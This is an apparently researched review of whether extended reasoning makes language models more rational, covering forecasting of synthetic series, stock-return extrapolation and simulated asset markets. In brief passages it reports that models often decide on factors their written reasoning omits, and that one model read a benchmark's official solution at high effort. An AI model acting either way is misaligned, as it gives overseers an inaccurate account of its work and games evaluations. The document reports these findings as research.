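# Does more reasoning make language models more rational? Evidence from forecasting and decision tasks

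## Reasoning before answering, and the standards of rationality

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have offered versions, known as reasoning models, that write out long reasoning before they answer. People now use these models to estimate the likelihood of events, forecast prices, and make choices on someone's behalf. Studies so far conflict on whether the extra reasoning makes these forecasts and choices more rational. Some find that it makes a model's choices more consistent or its forecasts of real events more accurate. Others find that several well-known decision biases remain unchanged, and in one simulated market a model produces price bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. The results differ partly because the studies varied different things and used different standards of rationality.

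### How a reasoning model works

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model uses the same procedure to generate reasoning tokens, the text in which it works on a problem before answering. OpenAI says a request can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The answer depends on these tokens too, so the model can still use early intermediate results when it writes the answer. In an example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It first writes three divisions, with remainders 147, 21 and 0, and then gives the answer, 21. On harder problems, a model also restates the question, tries approaches, checks its work and abandons some attempts. The model's weights,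 the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout. Test-time reasoning compute is the computation used for reasoning tokens when someone uses the trained model.

Longer reasoning is only one way to use more computation at this stage. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from two others: sampling many complete answers and taking a vote or picking the best, and searching over partly finished answers. A model that misreads the problem at the start of a single chain of reasoning can recover only by correcting itself later in that chain, whereas a vote over many chains can outweigh one bad start. The controls that most users see apply to a single chain.

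Developers train models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts and the training program makes the rewarded kinds more probable. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek started from its existing model DeepSeek-V3 and first rewarded attempts using fixed rules, which checked whether the final answer matched the known one, the code ran correctly and the text followed the required format. DeepSeek then trained the full R1 in several stages, the last of which added rewards for helpfulness and safety from models of human preference. In the evaluations described in the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a rule-based grader extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the true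 one. Other developers combine training methods differently. Hariri and colleagues cite Phi-4-reasoning, which learned from a curated set of worked solutions.

Rewards like these teach a model to reach answers that a program can verify. But a choice between two gambles often has no single correct answer, and a forecast of next year's unemployment rate cannot be checked until next year. We cannot tell from the training method alone whether skill at mathematics carries over to such tasks.

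A reader cannot settle whether a model is rational by inspecting its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that models very often decide on the basis of factors that their written reasoning never mentions. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of small reasoning models bidding in auctions, found cases in which a model computed the best option in its reasoning and then answered with another. The same reasoning text also led to different answers depending on whether the researchers closed the reasoning block before requesting the answer. In addition, OpenAI does not return its models' raw reasoning, and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. For these reasons, experiments on rationality mostly score the answers.

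### Three controls, and what they control

Users can influence the amount of reasoning in up to three ways. A switch turns reasoning on or off. A requested budget sets the maximum number of reasoning tokens the user allows. An effort setting offers coarser levels, such as none, low, medium and high. Anthropic introduced the switch and the budget together in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stressed that "the very same model" ran with reasoning on or off. OpenAI's reasoning models had effort settings but no way to turn reasoning off until GPT-5.1, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers.

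The option to turn reasoning off is disappearing again from the most capable models. The table pairs an older and a newer model from each of three companies, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and on Google's *Thinking*.

| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? | How the user sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Token budget |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Effort setting, medium by default |
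| GPT-5.1 | Yes, and off is the default | None, low, medium, high |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Effort setting without "none" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Token budget of up to 24,576 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Low, medium, high |

Some models, mostly cheaper ones, still let users turn reasoning off. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, allows this at high effort or below. But researchers often cannot compare a leading model of late 2026 with and without reasoning, so the cleanest evidence comes from older or smaller models.

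Realised reasoning, the number of reasoning tokens a model produces, can differ from the amount requested. This is because a budget only sets a maximum, an effort setting is only guidance, and the length of the reasoning also depends on the difficulty of the prompt. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, logged the tokens of every call and found that some services also convert a budget into an effort level or fail to enforce it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no effort level guarantees that a model will reason at all on a given request.

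Effort settings with the same name can work in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to respond to an effort keyword in the instructions. For Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the software enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. During training, the developers of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the setting is a line of text at the start of the prompt with a number from 1 to 100 (*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, 2026). Comparing effort levels therefore makes sense only within a model, since "high" on one model is no guide to "high" on another.

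More reasoning effort usually improves a model's scores on tasks with checkable answers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, cites DeepSeek's figures for V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when effort was raised from 25 to 100. The model produced about 2.5 times as many output tokens at the higher setting. Rationality is harder to score because the researcher must first choose a standard.

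### Four standards of rationality

A normative benchmark is the answer that a theory of rationality prescribes for a task, or a property that the theory says answers should have. The studies of reasoning models use four such benchmarks.

Under **rational expectations**, a standard for forecasts that the economist John Muth proposed in 1961, a person's expectation should equal the mathematical expectation under the true process, given the available information. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of language models trading in a simulated asset market, uses this standard. Suppose a commuter's train takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, at random. The rational expectation is 33 minutes. The commuter will be wrong every day, but the errors will average out to zero over time. If one 60-minute trip leads the commuter to expect 50 minutes the next day, that is overreaction,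 a larger response to recent data than the process warrants. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) identifies overreaction by checking whether outcomes tend to fall below forecasts that have been revised upwards. Researchers can apply the standard exactly only if they know the true process, which is easiest when they have built it themselves.

**Expected utility** is a standard for choices. Utility is how much someone values an outcome, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a €400 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen over the year, and insuring it costs €50. The average loss is €20, so an owner who values money in proportion to its amount declines the policy. An owner who would lose a job without the bicycle may reasonably buy it. The theory permits both choices, but it rules out patterns of choice that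 no set of values could produce, such as preferring policy A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers can therefore test for rationality without deciding what the chooser ought to want, which is why much of the work based on this standard measures consistency.

**Invariance to irrelevant information** requires that an answer stay the same when only something irrelevant changes. A patient who hears that 90 of 100 people survive an operation has learned the same fact as one who hears that 10 of 100 die, and should make the same decision. Researchers test this with pairs of prompts. In Kraishan's study, both prompts in a pair give the same relevant facts about a business decision, but one adds a manipulation, such as a stray number. Any systematic difference between the answers counts as bias. Kraishan states that this does not measure the quality of either answer.

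**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. A single day is almost no evidence of calibration, so testing it requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

A person or model can meet one of these standards and fail another. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. If the forecaster has satellite images and ignores them, the forecasts also violate rational expectations, which requires the use of available information. Similarly, a gambler who is convinced that a fair coin lands heads nine times in ten can bet consistently, maximise expected utility given that belief, and still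 lose steadily. Invariance is the easiest standard to meet without answering well, since a model that picks the fourth option on every question passes. A single rationality score therefore depends on which standards its designers included.

### What each kind of comparison can show about cause

Showing that reasoning made a model's answer rational requires a comparison, because the model might have given the same answer without reasoning. The studies use four kinds.

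The cleanest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to compare the same model weights with reasoning switched on and off. Kraishan did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and separately with GPT-5.1. If the model and questions are held fixed, and there are enough repeated runs to average out the randomness in sampling, any difference in the answers is due to switching reasoning on or off.

One weakness of even this design is that researchers who use a model over the internet cannot be sure that the provider hasn't changed it. The model offered as DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed during the work for *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026). When the researchers reran twenty earlier prompts with the same settings, the reasoning was only a fifth to a quarter as long. They left out the runs that would have compared two different models under one name.

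Turning reasoning off also may not eliminate it. Google warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still include reasoning-style text in its answers when its reasoning budget is zero. In tasks with many steps, a model can do some of the work in those steps instead of in its reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it needed an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort.

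An effort sweep compares the same model weights at several levels of reasoning effort. It can show whether a benefit keeps growing, levels off or reverses, which comparing reasoning on with reasoning off cannot. Sun and colleagues swept eight models on four benchmarks, with tasks and prompts held fixed, and found that averages can hide losses. When Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, went from low to medium effort on a test of graduate-level science, it had a net gain of 16 questions but failed all four attempts at each of five questions it had solved at low effort. Sun and colleagues note that some such reversals are due to chance.

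Higher effort also changed what the models did, as well as how long they worked. In one software benchmark, the project history happened to contain the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh, the second-highest setting. A comparison across effort settings includes the effects of such changes in behavior, so part of the apparent gain here may have come from looking up the answer. A forecasting test with web access would have the same problem if the outcome were already online.

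When a model runs at one effort setting, a correlation between the length of its reasoning and its accuracy is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer, at both low and high effort. Long reasoning will therefore often accompany wrong answers because both are common on hard problems. Researchers can avoid this confound by changing the effort setting themselves. When they raised it from low to high in this study, accuracy on the hardest third of the problems rose from 53.8% to 69.2%, while overall accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%.

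Reasoning cannot be turned off in some models, so researchers often use a sibling comparison, which compares a reasoning model with a separately trained non-reasoning model of the same family. The usual pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. R1 produces reasoning tokens and V3 does not, but R1 has also been through the reinforcement learning described above, which may have changed how it answers in other ways. A difference between the two is therefore the joint effect of the training and the reasoning. That may be all a company needs to know to choose which one to deploy, but it does not show that longer reasoning would help R1, or that reasoning rather than training made the difference.

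Comparisons across unrelated models are the weakest evidence on cause. As Hariri and colleagues note, two models may differ at once in their training data, reasoning style, computation and method of combining answers. The label "reasoning model" can also mislead. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasts by many models, found that its panel mixed models that reasoned by default with capable models that had reasoning off by default, such as GPT-5.1. Only two of the 28 models in its time-series experiments ran with reasoning on by default. Panels like this are useful for describing what models do and for suggesting hypotheses to examine with a same-weights test.

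### The prediction from dual-process psychology

The expectation that reasoning should help language models comes largely from an analogy with people. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish fast, automatic judgement (System 1) from slow, deliberate thought (System 2). In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs ten cents. A moment's checking shows that the bat alone would then cost $1.10, and that the right answer is five cents.

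*A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls models that answer directly System 1 and models that first generate explicit reasoning System 2. Psychologists attribute biases such as anchoring (the pull of a number one has just seen) and framing (the effect of wording, as with the operation above) to the fast System 1, and say deliberation can override them. Kraishan infers that, if the analogy with human thinking holds, a model's biases should shrink as the amount of reasoning it actually generates grows.

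The gains on mathematics make this plausible, and so does the finding that models reason longer on the problems that take people longer. But models could spend more effort on the same problems as people without correcting the same errors. Deliberation fixes the bat-and-ball answer because the person doubts the first answer and knows how to check it. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model room to doubt and check its first answer, but the model may instead use that room to justify an answer based on the irrelevant number. Its final answer may also not follow from its reasoning, as in the auction study.

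The prediction is strongest for invariance, which only requires noticing that a detail does not matter. It is weaker for rational expectations, because a forecaster with the wrong idea of the process can reason at length and still read too much into a single event. More reasoning could even worsen calibration, if a longer argument raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy.

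## Forecasting a series whose true process is known

Economists who want to test forecasts against rational expectations generate a series themselves and ask people to forecast it, because nobody knows the true process behind real series such as inflation or a share price. Several teams have since given the same task to language models. Some models overreacted much as people do, while others made nearly rational forecasts over short horizons. These studies don't establish whether reasoning affects the forecasts.

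### The experiment with people

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, used a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the previous one and on chance:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ρ)μ + ρxₜ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the current value, μ is the long-run mean and εₜ is a random shock that averages zero. The persistence, ρ, is the share of the current distance from the mean that carries over to the next period on average. At a persistence of 0, each value is independent of the last. At 1, the series is a random walk, which does not tend to return to any mean. The researchers used persistence levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a mean of 0 and a shock standard deviation of 20.

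They recruited 207 people online and assigned about 30 to each level. Each person saw 40 past values and forecast the next two, then saw one new value and forecast again, for 40 rounds. People earned more money for more accurate forecasts. Their forecasts did not affect the series, whereas forecasts in a market can move the price.

The rational forecast h periods ahead is μ + ρʰ(xₜ − μ). Participants did not know the persistence, ρ, but they could have estimated it from the values on the screen. Afrouzi and colleagues checked this by fitting a standard regression to the same values, and the persistence implied by its forecasts was close to the true one.

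To find the persistence that people's forecasts implied, the researchers regressed each forecast of the next value, Fₜ, on the current value:

Fₜ = c + ρ̂xₜ + error

The slope ρ̂ is the perceived persistence. If it is above the true ρ, the forecaster overreacts. For example, if the true persistence is 0.2 and the current value is 10 above the mean, the rational forecast is 2 above the mean. A forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.6 forecasts 6 above the mean, which is 4 too high on average. A typical shock is five times as large as this error, so detecting the overreaction requires estimating the slope over many rounds.

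People overreacted most when the series was least persistent. They perceived a persistence of about 1 for the random walk, which is correct, but about 0.45 when the true value was 0. In a separate experiment with 204 MIT engineering and computer science students, the researchers told half that the series was autoregressive and showed them the formula without its parameter values. Those students overreacted as much as the others. In a third experiment, people overreacted more when they forecast five periods ahead.

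### Repeats with models that did not reason

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave the task to six models, all now several generations old and none of them reasoning models. Three were large (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three were smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). The researchers simulated 100 series at each persistence level, showed the models a chart of the first 40 values and collected five rounds of forecasts.

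The large models passed the short-horizon test without reasoning first. When they forecast one period ahead, their perceived persistence was close to the true value at every level. The smaller models overreacted, and as with people, their perceived persistence exceeded the true value most for the least persistent series. Larger models also did better on the study's other questions about beliefs, but not on those about preferences.

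However, the large models' forecasts were not near-rational in every setting. The models began to overreact when Bini and colleagues described the process to them, as Afrouzi and colleagues had done with half of the MIT students. They also overestimated the persistence of the process when they forecast five periods ahead.

The five-period result may look more serious than it is because of how the researchers calculate perceived persistence. At that horizon the regression slope is ρ̂ to the fifth power, so they take its fifth root. If the true persistence is 0.2 and the current value is 10 above the mean, the rational five-period forecast is 0.003 above the mean. A model that forecasts 0.5 above the mean is off by only half a point in a series whose shocks have a standard deviation of 20, but its perceived persistence comes out at 0.55 instead of 0.2.

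### Overreaction before and after fine-tuning

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* repeated the experiment with a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. This model can answer with or without reasoning first, and the researchers do not state which mode they used. They supplied the 40 values as numbers instead of a chart and asked for the change from the latest value instead of the next level. Asking for a change may itself encourage overreaction, since a predicted change of zero repeats the latest value.

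The researchers measured overreaction with a different statistic, the error-revision coefficient. The model forecasts each value twice, first two periods ahead and then one period ahead, after seeing a new value. The revision is the later forecast minus the earlier one, and the error is the outcome minus the later forecast. The coefficient, b, is the slope from a regression of errors on revisions. A rational forecaster's revisions do not predict its errors, so b is zero. If b is −0.456 and the model raises a forecast by 10, the outcome falls short of the new forecast by 4.56 more, on average, than when the model does not revise its forecast.

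The researchers tried two instructions at the start of the prompt. In one, they told the model "You are a sophisticated rational investor." In the other, they defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 examples that paired a series with the rational forecast. Fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights and cost a few hundred dollars. The table gives b for new series from the same six processes.

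| True persistence | Original model | "Rational investor" | Warning about extrapolation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The "rational investor" instruction made almost no difference. The warning roughly halved the coefficient for the most persistent series but barely changed it when persistence was 0. After fine-tuning, none of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero.

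These coefficients are weaker evidence of overreaction than they look. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that noise in a forecast can make b negative by itself, because a forecast that happens to be too high increases the revision and lowers the error. The effect can be large. Imagine a forecaster who knows the true persistence but adds independent random noise, with standard deviation s, to every answer. In this experiment, that forecaster's coefficient would be

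b = −s² / (400ρ² + 2s²)

With s = 15, b runs from −0.50 at a persistence of 0 to −0.26 at a persistence of 1, which is close to the pattern for the original Qwen3-32B. Given this match, the model's negative coefficients and their resemblance to the human pattern are not enough to show that it gave too much weight to the latest value. The match also does not show that the model's forecasts were merely noisy. Perceived persistence would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not report it.

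The spread of the forecasts is better evidence that fine-tuning helped. At a persistence of 0, the rational forecast is always 0. Before fine-tuning, the model's one-period forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, almost as large as that of the series itself. After fine-tuning, it was 4.0.

The fine-tuned model's two-period forecasts improved less than its one-period forecasts. Their standard deviation fell only from 21.2 to 12.1, and their average moved further from the correct value of 0, from 3.0 to 6.0. This problem is not visible in the coefficient b. When successive values are independent, b is approximately minus the variance of the one-period forecasts divided by the sum of the variances of the one-period and two-period forecasts. For the fine-tuned model this gives about −0.10, near the measured −0.073. If the two-period forecasts had narrowed as much as the one-period forecasts,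 b would have stayed near −0.5, even though the forecasts would have been better.

### Extrapolation in stock-return forecasts

The same researchers also tested Qwen3-32B on stock returns, and directly measured how it responded to past values. They gave the model 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, a US share index, without names or dates that might let it recall the outcome. Nobody knows the true process for stock returns, so they compared the forecasts with the returns that followed.

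When a stock's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher on average. The actual return was about 0.5 points lower, though that estimate is imprecise. The model therefore extrapolated recent performance that did not continue. The "rational investor" instruction increased its response to 4.3 points, and the warning reduced it to 2.3.

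For this task the researchers fine-tuned the model separately, on actual returns from 2001 to 2011. In tests on data from 2016 to 2024, the fine-tuned model no longer extrapolated. Its response changed sign, to −1.2 points, more than twice the estimated reversal in actual returns. But its forecasts were far too optimistic, averaging 2.9% a month, up from 1.1% before fine-tuning, which had matched the actual average.

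Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, extrapolates from recent returns. They gave it the stocks from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week, along with the previous 12 weeks of returns. GPT-4o's forecasts nearly copied the order of the latest week's returns. A stock one place higher in that order was, on average, 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast, compared with 0.30 in the human contestants' forecasts and −0.02 in the actual results.

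The results were very similar when Chen and colleagues described the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow, so the tendency to extrapolate was not specific to stocks. This is some evidence against the suggestion in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* that models learn this tendency from financial journalism and investment forums, although a tendency learned there could also affect forecasts of other numbers.

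Chen and colleagues used a second task to compare prompts and models. Each model was given 12 months of S&P 500 returns and predicted whether the market would rise (scored 1), stay flat (0) or fall (−1) over the next six months. The table shows how strongly the predictions depended on the latest month's return. A coefficient of 9.17 means that the score rose by about 0.09 for each additional percentage point of return that month. Past monthly returns did not significantly predict what the market actually did.

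| Model and added instruction | Reasoned before answering? | Coefficient on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | No | 9.17 |
| GPT-4o, think step by step | Asked to, but extent unknown | 9.06 |
| GPT-4o, apply a suitable model | No | 7.61 |
| GPT-4o, avoid human biases | No | 9.65 |
| GPT-4o, summary of research on investors' extrapolation | No | 6.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none | No | 10.64 |
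| o1-preview, none | Yes | 8.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | Yes | 12.04 |

The research summary reduced GPT-4o's coefficient by about a third, more than any other instruction. Asking it to think step by step had almost no effect. This result is weak evidence about reasoning, because the standard prompt also required a fixed answer format with fields only for a prediction and a confidence level. Chen and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o wrote out any steps.

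o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer, and both still extrapolated. The coefficient for o1-preview was about the same as GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was the highest of all. o1-preview also gave more weight than GPT-4o to the two months before the latest one, and less to earlier months. So reasoning does not eliminate extrapolation. We cannot tell from these comparisons whether reasoning reduces extrapolation, because the models also differ in their training and the researchers did not run either reasoning model with its reasoning off.

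Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on returns they had generated themselves, so they knew the true process. They varied the correlation between one month's return and the next from −0.9 to 0.9 and asked the same six-month question. After a month one percentage point above average, a rational forecaster who recognised the process would expect the total return over the next six months to be about 0.2 points below normal at a correlation of −0.9, and 4.2 points above normal at 0.9. GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest month hardly changed, staying between 5.9 and 6.8. At −0.9, the series swings between high and low almost every month, which should be easy to recognise even from the 12 values GPT-4o was given.

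### Whether reasoning would reduce the overreaction

A literature search found no study that varies the amount of reasoning in the autoregressive experiment, and none that tests macroeconomic forecasts for rational expectations at different effort settings. Such studies may exist, but each of the closest ones found lacks something essential.

Bybee's *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023), which predates reasoning models, found that a model's expectations departed from rational ones in many of the same ways as the expectations people report in surveys. The model's macroeconomic forecasts responded too little to news, and its forecasts of stock returns extrapolated from past returns.

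Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to revise a growth forecast of 3% after two pieces of news. The models had to give the number before their written rationale, so the rationale could not affect it. In the role of a household, GPT-4o forecast income growth of 2.4% after good news about its own income and bad news about the national economy. When its own news was bad and the national news was good, it forecast 1.3%, so the household's own news affected the forecast more. This could be rational, since the prompt did not say how reliable each piece of news was.

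Other studies test reasoning models on series whose true process is unknown. Wang, Cheng and Liu (2025), in *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?*, found that models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could forecast real-world time series to some extent without training on the task, especially broad trends. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) examined short rationales that GPT-5 gave with its estimates of current economic indicators. Of these, 604 included a calculation that could be compared with the forecast GPT-5 then stated, and the two differed in 69.5% of cases. A forecaster can have good reasons to adjust a calculation, but correct arithmetic in a rationale does not guarantee a rational forecast.

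One study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), does vary effort, but its task is predicting the results of economic studies. The researchers compared GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort with the same model at high effort and a lower limit on output. Mean squared error was almost the same at both settings in two samples, and 8.7% larger at the lower setting in a third. The comparison covers only the top of the effort range, and it measures accuracy, which can change without any change in overreaction.

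The repeats of the autoregressive experiment still help in judging what reasoning might do. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B made much better one-period forecasts from the same kind of prompt, so the original model already had the information it needed to do better. Two short instructions did not remove the model's bias, but neither told it to calculate anything. This evidence does not establish the researchers' broader conclusion that a bias in a model's weights can be corrected only by changing the weights.

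The task requires calculation. A forecaster can average the 40 values, estimate how strongly each depends on the one before, and multiply the latest value's distance from the mean by that estimate. A reasoning model can do this arithmetic in its reasoning tokens. To explain the human results, Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people rely on the latest value because retrieving earlier ones takes effort. If something similar holds for language models, working through the whole series should also reduce overreaction.

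Reasoning would help less against a mistaken belief about how persistent a series is. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) tests such a belief as one of three explanations of human overreaction. Some of GPT-4o's explanations suggest a similar belief. When Chen and colleagues asked it to justify its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent positive returns as a sign of momentum.

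Researchers could settle the question for Qwen3-32B by giving it the same series with reasoning on and off, and comparing its perceived persistence with the true value in both settings. They would need many series, because an estimate of persistence from 40 values has a standard error of about 0.16 when the true persistence is near zero. A computer can generate as many new series as they need, and the model cannot have memorised any of them.

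## Simulated markets where forecasts move the price

Investors who expect a price to rise buy now, so forecasts in a market can move the price, unlike those in the autoregressive experiment. Economists reproduce this feedback in the laboratory by calculating each price from the participants' forecasts. *Machine Spirits* ran such a market with 15 language models and tested one of them with reasoning on and off.

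### How the market works

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, first ran this market with people. Six participants each advise a pension fund, and their only task is to forecast a share's price in each of 50 periods. A bank account pays 5% interest per period, and the share pays an average dividend of 3. The price in period t is

pₜ = (f̄ₜ₊₁ + 3) / 1.05

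where f̄ₜ₊₁ is the average of the six forecasts for the next period. At this price, an investor who expects to collect the dividend and then sell at f̄ₜ₊₁ earns 5%, the same as in the bank.

If the price never changes, p = (p + 3)/1.05, which gives p = 3/0.05 = 60. This is the fundamental value, the present value of all future dividends. If all six participants forecast 60, the price is 60 and they are right. If all six forecast 70, the price is (70 + 3)/1.05 = 69.5, so they are nearly right. Forecasts are therefore largely self-fulfilling, although the price ends up slightly closer to 60 than the average forecast. For example, the price stays at 300 only if the average forecast stays at 312.

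Participants know the interest rate and the average dividend, so they can calculate the fundamental value. They do not know the price equation or how many others are forecasting. They must forecast two periods ahead, because they predict the next price before they learn the current one. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. The program rejects forecasts above 1,000, but participants learn of this limit only if they try to exceed it.

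The researchers gave the language models almost the same instructions as the people. The main addition was a request to write a justification before each forecast.

### Rational bubbles, speculative bubbles and biased forecasts

A price above 60 does not by itself violate rational expectations. Suppose the share costs 160 and everyone expects 165 next period. Owners expect a gain of 5 and a dividend of 3, which together are 5% of 160, so they are as well off as with money in the bank. The forecast of 165 also produces a price of exactly 160. If the gap above 60 keeps growing by 5% per period, every forecast comes true. Economists call this a rational bubble:

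pₜ = 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ

where c is any positive number. Once participants know about the limit of 1,000, a rational bubble is impossible. Nobody would pay a price close to the limit, because it could not rise enough to match the bank's interest. That creates a new, lower limit, and the same argument applies again until the price is back at 60.

Speculative bubbles grow faster than rational ones. The researchers counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three consecutive periods. In a rational bubble, the logarithm of the gap between the price and 60 rises by about 0.049 per period. If it rose significantly faster during the climb, they classed the bubble as speculative.

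They also checked each agent's forecasts with the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, which regresses the realised price on the agent's forecast, fₜ:

pₜ = α₀ + α₁fₜ + error

For an unbiased forecaster, α₀ is 0 and α₁ is 1. If an agent's forecasts are always 10% too high, α₁ is about 0.91. The researchers called an agent biased if a statistical test rejected α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1.

### Results for 15 models and for people

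The table compares markets made up of six copies of one model with the six human markets. Peak prices are averages over runs, and the share of speculative bubbles is based only on runs that had a bubble.

| Forecasters | Runs | Peak price | Runs with a bubble | Speculative bubbles | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 790 | 83% | 80% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 6 | 913 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
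| OLMO-Think | 17 | 954 | 100% | 71% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 919 | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| o3 | 6 | 810 | 100% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 428 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 61 | 0% | – | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 60 | 0% | – | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 60 | 0% | – | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 95 | 0% | – | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 78 | 0% | – | 98% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 77 | 0% | – | 95% |
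| R1-Qwen | 17 | 73 | 0% | – | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 67 | 0% | – | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 66 | 0% | – | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 61 | 0% | – | 94% |

Five models formed bubbles, three kept prices at or very near 60, and seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents were biased. Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results on most measures, although its bubbles peaked sooner and deflated more slowly. They took 6.6 periods to peak, compared with 15.6 for people, and prices then took 8.6 periods to fall by half, compared with 3.2 for people.

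Unexpectedly, reasoning models were at both extremes. All eight models that either formed bubbles or stayed near 60 can reason before they answer. Of the seven models in between, five cannot, and the other two, R1-Qwen and R1-Llama, are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The OLMO models, from the research institute Ai2, allow a comparison within one model family. OLMO-Think formed a bubble in all 17 runs, while OLMO-Instruct, which does not reason first, formed none in 20.

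The low figures for o3 make its forecasts look more rational than they were. Only 17% of its bubbles met the test for speculation, but the rest were probably not rational bubbles. They reached an average of 810 in about eight periods. A rational bubble would have to start at about 570 to get there that quickly, but these participants had been given a hint that early prices would be between 0 and 100. A steep rise can fail the test if it lasts too few periods or grows too unevenly to be statistically significant.

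### The same model with and without reasoning

Qwen3-14B's reasoning can be turned on or off, so the researchers could run the same weights with and without it. They also ran the model without reasoning but with an instruction to extrapolate trends non-linearly.

| Qwen3-14B | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 20 | 100% | 75% |
| Reasoning off | 40 | 0% | 90% |
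| Reasoning off, told to extrapolate non-linearly | 40 | 52% | Not reported |

Reasoning caused the bubbles in this setting. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 without it, a difference far too large for chance, and nothing else about the model changed. The paper classes 19 of the 20 bubbles as speculative in its main results, but all 20 in an appendix. The average price and the spread of prices were also significantly higher with reasoning on. The result held across nine combinations of sampling randomness and memory of earlier answers, with the reasoning model forming a bubble in 56 of 58 runs.

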